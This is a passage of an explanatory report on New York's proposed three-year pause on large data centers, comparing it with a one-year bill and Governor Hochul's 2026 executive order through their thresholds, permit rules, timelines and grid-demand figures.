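# New York's Proposed Three-Year Pause on Large Data Centers

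## The New York bill, the New Jersey letter and the terms needed to follow them

On May 13, 2026, New York state legislators and campaign groups rallied at the Capitol in Albany for a bill that would halt approvals of large data centers for just over three years. Data centers are buildings full of computers that store files, serve websites and, increasingly, run artificial intelligence (AI). A day later, 60 groups in New Jersey asked their governor to order a halt there.

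The fullest account of the Albany rally comes from its organizers. According to *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a release by Food & Water Watch, the environmental group at the center of the campaign, more than 100 New Yorkers took part. The bill's sponsors spoke alongside environmental and consumer advocates, faith leaders, small business owners and local officials, and activists then met with 50 legislative offices. Spectrum News put the crowd at "nearly 100", according to Hoodline's *Albany Revolt Targets Data Center Boom With Three-Year Freeze* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The turnout was modest by either count, and the office visits were probably the more useful part of the day. One speaker, Cheryl Cordes, pictured in Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026), lives in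 the rural Genesee County town of Alabama, where a developer wants to build a 2.2-million-square-foot data center campus.

State Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles introduced the bill. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Queens Democrat who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, is co-prime sponsor. The bill is S9144 in the Senate and A10141 in the Assembly because each house numbers bills separately, and a final "A" marks the amended version. The amended Senate text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2026), lists 17 of the Senate's 63 members.

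Support outside the legislature had been building for months. Food & Water Watch's *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026) reports that more than 50 groups called for a moratorium (a temporary legal halt) in December 2025, before the bill was introduced. The number had passed 100 by March 2, according to Food & Water Watch's *100+ New York Groups Call for Passage of Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026), and 150 by the day of the rally. The supporters include the Sierra Club's Atlantic Chapter, the state League of Women Voters and the Public Utility Law Project, which represents utility customers. Nearly 500 small business owners added their own letter in late May, according to Food & Water Watch's *NY State Legislators and Advocates Demand AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

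For three years, the New York bill would bar state and local bodies from approving any new data center able to use 20 megawatts of electricity or more. During the pause, the state's environmental and utility regulators would study how these centers affect the environment and other customers' bills, then issue rules to limit the damage and make the centers pay the full cost of serving them.

In a letter described in Food & Water Watch's *60 Groups to Gov. Sherrill* (2026), the New Jersey groups urged Governor Mikie Sherrill to use her emergency powers to declare a moratorium on approving or starting construction of new data centers. They wanted her to address residents' concerns about power, water, chemical pollution and noise before anyone builds more.

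### What a large data center does

Most of what people do online ends up in a data center. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a policy brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government in Albany, traces a single request. A browser looks up the address of the server that holds a web page, then sends the request in small packets over fiber-optic cable. At the data center, switches direct the packets to the right rack, and the server there reassembles them, fetches the page and sends it back. The whole process usually takes less than a tenth of a second.

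A question to an AI chatbot travels the same way, but the server has to compute an answer instead of fetching one. It does this with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips suited to the heavy mathematics of AI. Developers need these chips first to train a model, which means running enormous amounts of data through it until it learns the patterns, and then to run it for millions of users. Running the model also takes a great deal of computing, so demand for the chips continues after training ends.

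This equipment runs day and night and gives off intense heat, so a data center needs constant cooling, often with water. It also needs batteries and backup generators, commonly diesel, to keep it running during a power cut. Much of the local opposition concerns the cooling and backup machinery, because it produces the noise and exhaust and uses much of the water.

AI has also made the buildings bigger. Scott says the average company-owned data center is 5 to 10 megawatts, while a "hyperscale" center has at least 5,000 servers and is typically rated at 100 megawatts. Campaigners use "hyperscale" more loosely, for anything the bill would cover. Industry forecasters expect the average American data center to grow from 40 megawatts in 2025 to 60 in 2028. Data centers used about 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, and the estimates Scott cites for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12 percent,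 which is too wide a range to plan around either end.

One industry directory listed 134 data centers in New York in early 2026, far fewer than Virginia's 570. Kelles attributes the new interest to the state's cool climate, plentiful fresh water, available land and existing energy infrastructure.

### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

Both sides of the debate quote electricity figures, and they sometimes confuse megawatts with megawatt-hours. A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a facility uses electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the amount it uses over time. A facility that draws 1 MW for one hour uses 1 MWh. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW.

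The bill's 20 MW threshold is a figure for power. To turn it into energy, multiply by the 8,760 hours in a year:

20 MW × 8,760 hours = 175,200 MWh

Scott uses a national average of 10,791 kilowatt-hours per household per year, or about 10.8 MWh. At that rate, a 20 MW center running at full power all year uses as much electricity as roughly 16,000 homes. With two and a half people per home, that is a town of about 40,000. John Reichman of the New Jersey coalition EmpowerNJ made this comparison in support of the letter to Sherrill, likening a 20 MW center to the governor's hometown of Montclair, population nearly 40,000. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison leaves out the town's shops and offices and assumes that the center always runs at its maximum. A center that averages 70 percent of its maximum uses as much electricity as about 11,000 homes.

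In support of the bill, Gonzalez said that 48 proposed data centers in New York would need 11 GW, the equivalent of 11 million households. Using Scott's figure for household consumption, it would be about 9 million. Gonzalez's number implies that a home uses somewhat less, an average of one kilowatt, which is a common rule of thumb and not unreasonable. Roger Downs of the Sierra Club made a mistake at a press conference on June 1, when he said that the proposed centers' 10,000 MW exceeds New York City's "total daily power usage". But 10,000 MW is a rate, so it can't be compared with a daily total. Over a full day, that rate adds up to 240,000 MWh, which is the figure to compare with the city's daily usage.

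Engineers have to build power plants and lines for the highest demand at any one moment, which they measure in megawatts. Households pay mainly for the energy they use, measured in kilowatt-hours. A new data center can therefore affect household bills through both the equipment the grid needs to serve it and the price of electricity.

### Who controls what

Four state-level bodies come up throughout the debate.

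The Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) issues state environmental permits, including those for air emissions, water use and water discharges. For example, a data center with many diesel generators may need a DEC air permit.

The Public Service Commission (PSC) sets utility rates, and its staff agency, the Department of Public Service (DPS), does the analysis behind its decisions. The PSC was already working on data centers when the rally took place. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had proposed that developers "bring their own generation", meaning secure a power supply for their projects instead of relying on the existing one, and the public comment period on that proposal also closed on May 13, according to CNHI's *Clean Air group state lawmakers rally in Buffalo against tech billionaires*.

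The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale market in which utilities buy power. It is not a state agency, and the bill refers to it only as "the federally designated bulk system operator". NYISO also keeps the interconnection queue, the list of projects that have asked to connect to the grid and are waiting for it to study them. WAMC's *Data center regs advance as opposition to Albany site grows* (2026) reports that the queue had 51 requests from large users of power as of May 2026, up from 6 in 2022. Counts of the data centers in the queue vary. Gonzalez's May figure was 48 projects and 11 GW, while a June release from the senator's office, New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, gives 28 large data centers and 9,682 MW. Projects frequently join and leave the queue, and a request to connect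 comes long before a building is finished.

None of these bodies alone decides whether a data center can be built. Local governments usually control the site through zoning, special use permits and building codes, and local development agencies can grant tax breaks. The state regulates pollution and electricity rates. No single federal law governs where data centers may go, as Scott notes, but general statutes such as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act apply.

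Projects can advance or stall at different public bodies. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) describes several projects as they stood in early June. Near Massena, in the far north of the state, the local planning board was reviewing a 635 MW complex with 316 diesel generators. In the village of Ilion, the developer of a 200 MW center had applied to DEC to enter a state program for cleaning up contaminated industrial land. A 300 MW project in the Town of Tonawanda, outside Buffalo, was on hold because of a backlog at NYISO, which the developer called a temporary delay. A pause on one body's approvals can leave the others free to continue, so it matters that the three-year bill would freeze both state and local approvals.

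### From February to December 2026

Krueger and Kelles introduced the three-year bill on February 6, 2026, and the Albany rally followed on May 13. On June 4 both houses passed a different measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642/A11560), with a one-year pause (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). Hochul did not sign it over the summer. On July 14 she issued an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for a year (WXXI News, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, 2026) and applies to data centers of 50 MW or more (Washington Examiner, *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*, 2026). The PSC published a draft plan for the accompanying review in September and held a technical conference on October 28, while campaigners outside it complained that the plan was too narrow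 (readMedia, *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!*, 2026). The one-year bill was part of a backlog of more than 750 bills that the legislature had passed that session, as *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) reported in September. Hochul won re-election in November with the bill still unsigned. On December 2 Gonzalez was at another rally, and the bill was still "making its way to the governor's desk" (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026). The governor had until the end of the year to act.

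### The two sides

Supporters of a pause argue that before New York approves more large data centers, it should study how they will affect electricity bills, water, air and neighborhoods, and write rules to match. They do not all want the same thing after the pause. Krueger has said good rules would let the state enjoy the economic benefits of data centers, and Senator Rachel May, a cosponsor, says data centers can be part of a growing technology economy. Food & Water Watch, the first organization to call for a nationwide moratorium, regards the industry's unchecked expansion as one of the biggest environmental and social threats of this generation.

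Opponents argue that a statewide halt would drive investment and construction jobs to other states, and that rising electricity costs have many causes besides data centers. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, warned that companies could read a three-year halt as a sign that they are "not welcome", according to Hoodline. The Business Council of New York State later made a similar case against the one-year bill, according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, objected only to that bill's 12-month freeze. He said "we want these jobs", which his union's members have trained for years to do.

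## Which data centers the pause would cover

Whether a pause would stop a project depends first on the legal definition of a data center. Under the amended text of the three-year bill (New York State Senate, 2026), a facility counts as a data center only if it meets all four requirements, which concern power, location, ownership and purpose.

### The definition in the three-year bill

The bill covers data centers "capable of using twenty megawatts of electricity or more". Data centers rarely run at their maximum, but one that averages 12 MW still counts if it could draw 20. So does one that opens half empty and fills with servers over several years. The bill has no rule for measuring capability. It could mean the size of the grid connection or the combined rating of the servers and cooling machinery, which can differ by several megawatts at the same site. The source of the electricity makes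 no difference, so a center that runs on its own gas turbines also counts.

The power test applies to everything on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", taken together. A developer therefore can't avoid the bill by putting three 15 MW buildings on neighboring lots. "Otherwise connected" is vague. It might cover two buildings a mile apart that share a private power line, but it can't cover every pair of buildings joined by fiber-optic cable, since that would include most of the internet.

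The buildings must also have a common owner or operator, or owners under common control. Control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, through shares, a contract or other means. Developers often set up a separate company for each project, and without this clause they could split a campus among companies so that it counted as several data centers. The number of tenants doesn't matter, so a landlord who rents space to fifty small customers has one data center.

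Finally, the facility must be "designed or intended to be primarily engaged in" data processing, storage or transport, web hosting, streaming support, or other services under code 518210 of the North American Industry Classification System. Government statisticians use that system to classify businesses by activity, and code 518210 covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. This test excludes a car factory or a hospital with a server room, because neither is primarily a data center. The definition includes "infrastructure within an existing structure", so it covers an old warehouse that a developer fills with servers.

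The bill never mentions cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete to solve calculations and earn new coins. On an ordinary reading, the bill probably covers mines, because a mine is a building full of computers that process data all day. A miner could object that code 518210 describes services, and a company that mines coins for itself isn't providing a service to anyone. But that argument would also exempt a company that trains its own AI models in its own building, which the sponsors can't have intended. A court would probably prefer the broader reading.

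The bill has no exemption for research either. A public university that wanted a 20 MW supercomputer would have to wait until the pause ended.

### How the one-year bill and the executive order differ

The one-year bill has a longer ladder of thresholds. In New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), the text as introduced on June 1, a data center is a facility with a peak demand of 1 MW or more, and a "large" one has a peak demand of at least 20 MW. Only large data centers face the pause. The smaller ones have other duties:

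- From 1 MW, a center must meet energy efficiency goals, which state agencies would set within a year.
- From 5 MW, it must get at least a third of its electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90 percent from 2040. Its builders must also pay prevailing wages, the standard local rates for each trade.

Peak demand differs slightly from capability. A center that has equipment for 22 MW but never draws more than 19 would meet the three-year bill's test but arguably not the one-year bill's. For an unbuilt center, regulators would have to rely on the developer's forecast under either bill.

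The one-year bill also applies only to facilities that receive electric, gas or water service from a utility or municipality, or have asked for it. This condition is easy to meet, because even a center with its own gas turbines would normally still buy gas or water. The bill excludes facilities that a public research institution owns or controls and uses for research. It is somewhat clearer about cryptocurrency than the three-year bill, because it covers "computing infrastructure" in general, whether or not the owner sells a service.

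Governor Hochul's executive order covers facilities that "consume or can consume" at least 50 MW, according to *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Polk. The test is again how much power a facility can use. The order exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The research exemption includes quantum computing and biomedical work, and the education exemption includes Empire AI, a consortium that gives New York universities shared computing power.

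| | Three-year bill | One-year bill | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause starts at | 20 MW | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| Measure of power | What the center is capable of using | Peak demand | What it consumes or can consume |
| Land counted together | Adjacent or otherwise connected sites | The same site | The same or contiguous sites |
| Ownership | Common owner, operator or control | Common ownership or control | No test in Davis Polk's account |
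| Main exclusions | Facilities with another main purpose | Public research; manufacturing | Manufacturing, research, education, medical care |

The one-year bill, as introduced, doesn't include the order's exemptions for education and medical care, although another law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), attributes them to the bill as well. A private hospital network with a 20 MW computing center would be exempt under the order but would probably have to wait under the bill.

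The order may not cover cryptocurrency mines. Davis Polk describes a covered center as one that provides "data storage, cloud computing, and/or content delivery" around the clock, and a mine provides none of these services. Whether mines are covered depends largely on whether every item in the order's list is a requirement or just a typical feature.

### What 20 and 50 megawatts amount to

A 20 MW data center can use 175,200 MWh in a year, enough to supply roughly 16,000 average American homes. A 50 MW center can use 438,000 MWh, enough for about 41,000.

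New York homes use less electricity than the national average, partly because so many are apartments and relatively few have electric heating. At roughly 7 MWh a year per home, the 20 MW center would use as much electricity as about 25,000 New York homes, and the 50 MW center as much as about 63,000. These are upper limits because no center runs at full power every hour.

The size of an AI data center is more naturally measured in chips. A recent high-end AI chip draws somewhat over a kilowatt, or perhaps 2 kilowatts including its share of the rest of the server, the networking and the cooling. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 20 MW could run about 10,000 chips, 50 MW about 25,000, and the 635 MW complex proposed near Massena more than 300,000. Newer chips tend to need more power each, so the same building can run fewer of them.

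A typical hyperscale data center is twice the order's threshold and five times the bills' threshold, but an average company-owned data center could still go ahead under all three measures.

### Projects near the line

A 45 MW data center is more than twice the minimum size covered by either bill, but the executive order doesn't cover it. Davis Polk advises clients to consider whether they can restructure a project to stay below 50 MW, and some developers will presumably propose centers just under that size.

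DataBank wants to expand its data center in Orangeburg, in Rockland County. On the day Hochul signed the order, the Rockland County Business Journal reported that it doesn't affect the expansion because the site stays under 50 MW.

A campus built in phases is harder to classify. Suppose a developer plans four 15 MW buildings on one property. Under the three-year bill, the finished campus is clearly a single 60 MW data center. But the first building alone is below the 20 MW threshold, so the developer could argue that the pause doesn't cover it and that only the second building would push the site over. The bill doesn't specify whether to count phases that exist only on a site plan. If regulators don't count them, a developer could put up one building during the pause and add the rest later. Counting them might block a small first building because the company has vague plans to expand.

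The one-year bill makes a project's size somewhat easier to determine, because it also covers facilities that have only requested utility service. A developer who has applied to a utility for 60 MW would struggle to present the project as a 15 MW one. The executive order covers both construction and expansion, but it is unclear from the law firms' summaries whether a 40 MW center that adds 15 MW should count as 40 MW or 55 MW. The order's purpose suggests 55 MW.

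If two unrelated companies each build a 15 MW data center on adjoining land, neither bill covers them, because each center is under 20 MW and no single company owns or controls both. Two 30 MW centers would each be over 20 MW on their own. If one company operated both 15 MW centers, the three-year bill would count them together, because it combines sites that the same company owns *or* operates. The one-year bill combines only facilities "at the same site", so even a single owner might be able to keep two adjoining lots separate.

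The order could count two neighboring 30 MW data centers as one 60 MW data center even if different companies own them. Davis Polk says it covers a "facility or group of facilities" on the same or contiguous sites, and mentions no ownership test. Read literally, that would make each company's permit depend on what the other was building. DEC may well decide not to read it that way.

Developers can't avoid the order by calling the building something else. According to Kosek and Lee's *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (2026), DEC may require applicants to state in writing whether their project involves a data center before it treats an application as complete. The research exemption looks like a bigger gap. Davis Polk says it isn't limited to public institutions, and an AI company could describe a center for training experimental models as a research facility.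 The firm suggests that clients check whether an exemption applies to them.

### How much developers have proposed

Several figures for proposed data centers differ by more than 3,000 MW, and they come from different dates and count different things. *Power Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of the grid operator NYISO, has the most complete count, but it covers every kind of large user, including chip factories and hydrogen plants. The governor's order, as quoted by DLA Piper, counts only data centers. Earlier NYISO slides (2025) give another total for new loads of all kinds.

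| Date | Amount requested | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,045 MW | 6 large loads of all kinds (NYISO) |
| 2025 | Over 11,000 MW | New loads of all kinds (NYISO) |
| February 2026 | More than 9,000 MW | Growth in data center use (three-year bill) |
| May 1, 2026 | 12,670 MW | 51 large loads of all kinds (NYISO) |
| May 2026 | Nearly 12,000 MW | Data centers (executive order) |
| May 2026 | 11,000 MW | 48 data centers (Gonzalez) |
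| June 2026 | 9,682 MW | 28 large data centers (Gonzalez's office) |

The May figures are roughly consistent. If data centers account for nearly 12,000 of the 12,670 MW, factories and other large users make up the remaining 700 MW or so. A third law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), gives "more than 12 gigawatts" of data center requests, but that is probably the total for all large users.

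The June figure of 9,682 MW in 28 projects doesn't match the others. It may be an older count, which would also explain why it is close to the "more than 9,000" MW in the February bill. Or the senator's office may have left out smaller projects. The 20 projects in the May count but missing from the June one total about 1,300 MW, or 66 MW each, which is small for this queue. Either way, the best current numbers are still those from May 2026, which show nearly 12,000 MW of data centers within a total of 12,670 MW.

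The choice between 20 and 50 MW probably makes little difference to the total demand covered, because most of the proposed demand comes from projects well above both thresholds. The average request in the queue is about 250 MW. Even if 25 of the 51 projects were smaller than 50 MW, they could account for at most 1,250 MW, a tenth of the total. The higher threshold would still exempt some projects that matter a great deal to their neighbors.

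### Why the queue overstates what developers will build

On May 1, only one of the 51 projects in the queue was under construction. Another 33 had yet to complete the system impact study, in which NYISO checks how a new load would affect the high-voltage grid, and NYISO hadn't started the study for most of them. More than 8,000 MW of the data center requests arrived in 2025, according to the executive order.

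After the study, a developer still needs permits, financing and usually a customer for the computing power. NYISO notes that some projects fail at these stages and others take much longer than planned. Its forecasters expect large loads, including the factories, to add up to about 2,880 MW by 2040, which is less than a quarter of the queue.

The three-year bill's findings wrongly state that data center use "has been projected to increase by more than 9,000 MW". That figure fairly describes what developers had asked for, but NYISO's projection is less than a third as large. The lower projection weakens the case for a pause because the threat to the grid is smaller than the bill's figure suggests. It also weakens the case against a pause because the investment New York could lose is smaller too.

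### The comparison with New York households

The same finding equates 9,000 MW with "approximately double the electricity use of all New York households combined". The bill cites no source for this, but it is possible to check:

9,000 MW × 8,760 hours = 78.8 million MWh a year

New York's roughly 7.7 million households use about 54 million MWh of electricity a year, at 7 MWh each. The data centers would use 78.8 million MWh if they ran at their maximum all year, roughly one and a half times as much. They would use about as much as the households if they averaged 70 percent of their maximum. The 78.8 million MWh would be double household use only if each household used about 5.1 MWh a year, which is too low and less than half the national average.

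Gonzalez's rule of one kilowatt per household doesn't support the bill either. By that rule, 9,000 MW equals the demand of 9 million households, which is more than the state has but far less than double the state's total.

The claim that data centers would use more electricity than all New York households would have been defensible if developers built everything in the queue and the centers ran at or near full power. A more realistic comparison uses the 1,700 MW of new data centers in NYISO's latest ten-year reliability study. Those centers would occupy a few dozen buildings at most, but running constantly they would use 14.9 million MWh a year, a little over a quarter of what the state's households use.

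### What the new demand would mean for reliability

New York's grid has little room for large new users, even if most projects in the queue are never built. Since 2019, 4,400 MW of power plant capacity has left service, and new or upgraded plants have added 2,900 MW, according to NYISO. Spare capacity for a normal summer peak was down to 417 MW in 2026, less than the Massena complex alone would need.

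Every two years, NYISO looks ahead a decade in its Reliability Needs Assessment. In July, Popa and Burrell (2026) presented draft results in *2026 RNA* that showed a statewide shortage of about 200 MW in 2033, growing to more than 1,800 MW in 2036. The final figures in November were 225 MW in 2033 and 1,850 MW in 2036, as Walton reported in *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033* (2026). This was the first statewide shortage NYISO had found.

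The standard behind these figures is that shortages should force the grid operator to cut customers off on no more than one day in ten years, or 0.1 days a year. In the July results, the expected rate reaches 0.115 days a year in 2033 and 0.596 in 2036, or about one day every 20 months. The megawatt figures are how much "perfect capacity" (power plants that never break down or run out of fuel) New York would need to meet the standard again. Because real plants sometimes break down or run out of fuel, the state would need to build more than 1,850 MW.

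Data centers are one of several causes. Popa and Burrell list three main influences on the results: about 2,700 MW of new large loads, the planned retirement of 517 MW of small gas plants, and about 2,600 MW of older plants that may no longer be available. They also assume that neighboring states will have less power to spare in an emergency. Better transmission lines inside New York wouldn't solve the problem, because by the 2030s there wouldn't be enough electricity to transmit.

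The final assessment splits the new large loads into 1,700 MW of data centers and 1,000 MW of industrial facilities, according to Headwaters Wire's *New York grid operator identifies statewide supply shortfall beginning in 2033* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The assessment also shows that if all the new data centers cut their use during peak periods, the 2036 shortage would fall by more than half, from 1,850 MW to 850 MW.

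That result supports rules more than a long halt. A three-year pause that began in 2026 or 2027 would end around 2030, before the statewide shortage starts, so the postponed centers could still open in time to make it worse. A condition on the centers that eventually open would help, such as a requirement to cut their power use when the grid is under strain, and a pause could give regulators time to write it. But NYISO warns that many data centers have limited ability to reduce their load, so the 850 MW case is optimistic.

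The forecast may also overstate demand. Potomac Economics (2025), the firm that monitors NYISO's markets, argued that reliability forecasts should leave out some of the growth in large loads. Developers look at power prices and supply before they commit, and regulators can slow new connections if the grid is short, so some of the demand would never appear under the conditions the forecast describes. Counting it could lead the state to order power plants or lines that it doesn't need. The firm was commenting on the previous year's plan, but the same reasoning applies to the 1,700 MW of data centers in the new one. It applies less to the retiring gas plants and the older units, which will keep aging whether or not anyone builds data centers.

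## Which permits stop and when they resume

A pause affects only those large data centers that still need one of the approvals it stops. The three-year bill would stop nearly every kind of approval at every level of government in New York. The one-year bill and the executive order stop only approvals from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), so a project that needs no further DEC approval can go ahead.

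### What the three-year bill would freeze

The New York State Senate's amended text bars public bodies from issuing a "permit, certificate, license, or other form of approval" to site, build or start operating a covered data center. The ban applies to state agencies, counties, cities, towns, villages and public benefit corporations, which are government-owned bodies such as the New York Power Authority.

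Siting approvals include rezonings and special use permits. Construction approvals include building permits and DEC's permission to fill a wetland. Before opening, a center normally needs a certificate of occupancy from the local government and perhaps a DEC permit to run its generators. A developer who already had zoning approval when the pause began still could not get a building permit.

The bill has no exemption for projects under construction. A developer with a valid building permit could finish the building, but the town couldn't issue a certificate of occupancy, and the data center might sit idle until the pause ended. This outcome is harsh enough that the bill's drafters may not have intended it.

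The freeze doesn't apply to the modification, renewal, reissuance or recertification of an existing approval, so a data center that is already open can renew its air permit and stay open. The bill doesn't limit the size of a modification. If the owner of a 30 MW center asked DEC to modify its air permit to add generators for another 30 MW, DEC could treat the request as an exempt modification or as new construction, and the bill gives little guidance on which.

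The bill would take effect on the 30th day after it becomes law and would cover every permit application still pending on that day. A town board that favors a project could approve it before then, but the developer would still need any later approvals.

Agencies could keep working on applications during the pause, because the bill stops them only from issuing approvals. Planning boards could hold hearings and DEC could review studies, so some projects might be ready for approval on the day the pause ended. NYISO could also keep studying requests to connect to the grid, because it isn't a government body. Most utilities are private companies, so they could keep planning substations.

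It is less clear whether the pause would stop tax breaks. The county industrial development agencies that grant them are public benefit corporations. A developer would argue that a tax break is financial help, not permission to build. Opponents would reply that the agency votes to approve a particular project on a particular site, and that some projects won't go ahead without the tax break.

### What the sponsors changed

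The ban in S9144, the first version of the New York State Senate bill, began "No new permits of any kind". This wording was probably narrower than that of the amended bill, S9144A, which covers any "form of approval". Under S9144, a developer could have argued that towns remained free to issue site plan approvals, zoning variances and certificates of occupancy, because none of these has the word "permit" in its name.

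The amended version also replaces the word "new" with the explicit exemption for renewals and modifications. Under the first version, the owner of an existing center would have had to argue that a renewed permit isn't a new one.

S9144 required DEC to base its rules on a formal environmental review, which implied finishing the review first. S9144A explicitly requires DEC to finish the review first, so a late review would clearly delay the end of the pause. The minimum length of the pause is the same in both versions.

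### Three years and 90 days at the least

The length of the pause depends on two agencies. It ends 90 days after DEC has issued its environmental rules for data centers and the PSC has issued its orders on rates. Suppose the governor had signed the bill on July 1, 2026:

- **July 31, 2026:** The law takes effect, 30 days after enactment, and the freeze begins.
- **January 1, 2028:** DEC may issue its final environmental report from this date, 18 months after enactment. The PSC's report on rates is due by the same date.
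- **July 1, 2029:** The PSC may issue its orders from this date, three years after enactment.
- **July 31, 2029:** DEC may issue its rules from this date, three years after the law took effect.
- **October 29, 2029:** The freeze ends, 90 days after DEC's rules, if both agencies acted on the earliest possible day.

The freeze would have lasted 1,186 days, or three years and 90 days. DEC's rules determine the earliest end date because DEC's three-year period would have started 30 days after the PSC's.

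The bill never reached the governor, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the legislature that convenes in January 2027. If the same text became law on July 1, 2027, the pause could not end before October 29, 2030.

The bill sets no latest date for the pause to end. It bars DEC from issuing its rules before three years have passed but sets no deadline for issuing them, and the same is true of the PSC's orders. In the 2026 example, if DEC took an extra year to issue its rules, the pause would last until October 29, 2030. If DEC took no extra time but the PSC issued its last order on January 1, 2030, the pause would last until April 1 of that year.

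It could also be hard to tell when the agencies have finished. The PSC must issue "any additional orders necessary" to limit the effect of data centers on other customers' rates. If it issued one order and a consumer group argued that another was necessary, a cautious town might hesitate to start approving projects again. The bill also doesn't address what happens if a court strikes down DEC's rules after the 90 days have passed.

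A developer could ask a judge to order DEC to act. Judges usually grant such requests when an agency has failed to carry out a clear duty, but it would be hard to show that DEC is late when the law sets no deadline. Supporters publicly defend the bill as a temporary halt, so a maximum length, even a generous one, would have been an obvious provision.

### A fixed year in the one-year bill

Under the one-year bill, as introduced in the New York State Senate, DEC couldn't issue any permit, certificate, registration, license or other approval to a large data center for one year after the law takes effect. The law would take effect as soon as the governor signs it. If Hochul signs on December 31, 2026, DEC could start issuing permits again on December 31, 2027.

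The pause's end date doesn't depend on any study or rule. The bill gives DEC up to 18 months to finish its environmental report, so the pause could end six months before the report is due, and new approvals could come before the study supporters want.

Some projects would have to wait slightly longer than a year. The developer must hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before DEC issues an approval, and must give residents at least 30 days' notice. Developers can do both during the pause, but those who start afterward need about four more months.

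The bill exempts renewals and modifications, as the three-year bill does. It also exempts any large data center "commencing construction" by the date the law takes effect. It doesn't define that phrase, which could mean pouring foundations or just clearing trees. The bill was still unsigned in early December, so developers with local approvals have had almost six months to break ground.

### No fixed end to the executive order

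Hochul's order directs DEC to hold certain applications "in abeyance", which means neither approving nor rejecting them. The order covers an application only if the approval is discretionary and DEC had not declared the application complete before July 14, 2026.

An approval is discretionary if officials use their judgment to decide whether to grant it and on what conditions. The order does not affect ministerial approvals, which officials must grant to anyone who meets a fixed list of requirements.

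An application is "complete" when it has everything DEC needs to begin its formal decision. DEC's procedures normally require either a finding that the project won't have significant environmental effects or an acceptable draft of a full impact statement. A large, contested project can take a year or more to get that far, so most of the big proposals miss the cutoff, including some whose developers had been talking to DEC for months.

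DLA Piper points out that the order has no exemption for projects under construction. A half-built center with an incomplete DEC application has to wait under the order but would be exempt from the one-year bill. A center with a complete application but no construction does not have to wait under the order but would not be exempt from the bill.

It is less clear whether the pause covers permit renewals. Kosek and Lee find nothing in the text that extends it to renewals for ongoing construction, but they warn that DEC may interpret it more broadly. Even if it does, a delayed renewal should do little harm, because under New York's general law on licenses, an existing permit usually stays in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application.

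The pause ends when DPS, the PSC's staff agency, submits a final generic environmental impact statement and the accompanying findings. The governor's press release describes a pause of up to one year, but the order sets no deadline for the statement, according to Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Two other law firms, Foley & Lardner and Davis Wright Tremaine, also found no deadline. Kosek and Lee write that the statement is due within 12 months but later in the same note call that figure "a target". The order does require a DEC report on water withdrawals within 12 months, which might explain the confusion.

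In early October, Hochul defended the pause after visiting a farm near a proposed data center in Dutchess County. The state was still developing its rules, according to the staff report *Hochul defends data center permit pause after Hudson Valley farm roundtable* (2026). DPS could finish its review by July 2027, but most of the work remained in October. The governor can also amend or revoke the order at any time, which makes it the least predictable of the three pauses for developers.

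| | Three-year bill | One-year bill | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose approvals stop | State, local governments and public authorities | DEC | DEC |
| Which approvals | All those for siting, construction or start of operation | All | Discretionary ones |
| Pending applications | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen unless complete before July 14, 2026 |
| Projects under construction | No exemption | Exempt | No exemption |
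| Renewals and modifications | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear |
| Earliest end | Three years and 90 days after it takes effect | One year after signing | When DPS finishes its review |
| Latest end | None | One year after signing | None |

If Hochul signs the one-year bill, its pause will run at the same time as the order's. A 30 MW project would face only the bill's pause. A 100 MW project would have to wait for whichever pause ended later.

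### Projects that need no DEC permit

DEC issues permits for particular activities, such as burning fuel or building in a wetland, rather than for data centers as such. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that a project of more than 50 MW may fall outside the order if it needs only local approvals.

The easiest way to avoid needing a DEC permit is probably to reuse an old industrial building. The site may have no wetlands to disturb, and the developer can buy water from the town. DEC generally requires a withdrawal permit only from someone who can take at least 100,000 gallons a day directly from a lake, river or well. A center that uses the town's sewers may not need a state discharge permit either.

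Backup generators are harder to avoid. A center with 50 MW of diesel generators could produce 25 million kilowatt-hours if it ran them for 500 hours a year, a common assumption for emergency equipment. Large new diesel generators typically have to meet a federal limit of 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour:

25,000,000 kWh × 6.4 g = 160 metric tons

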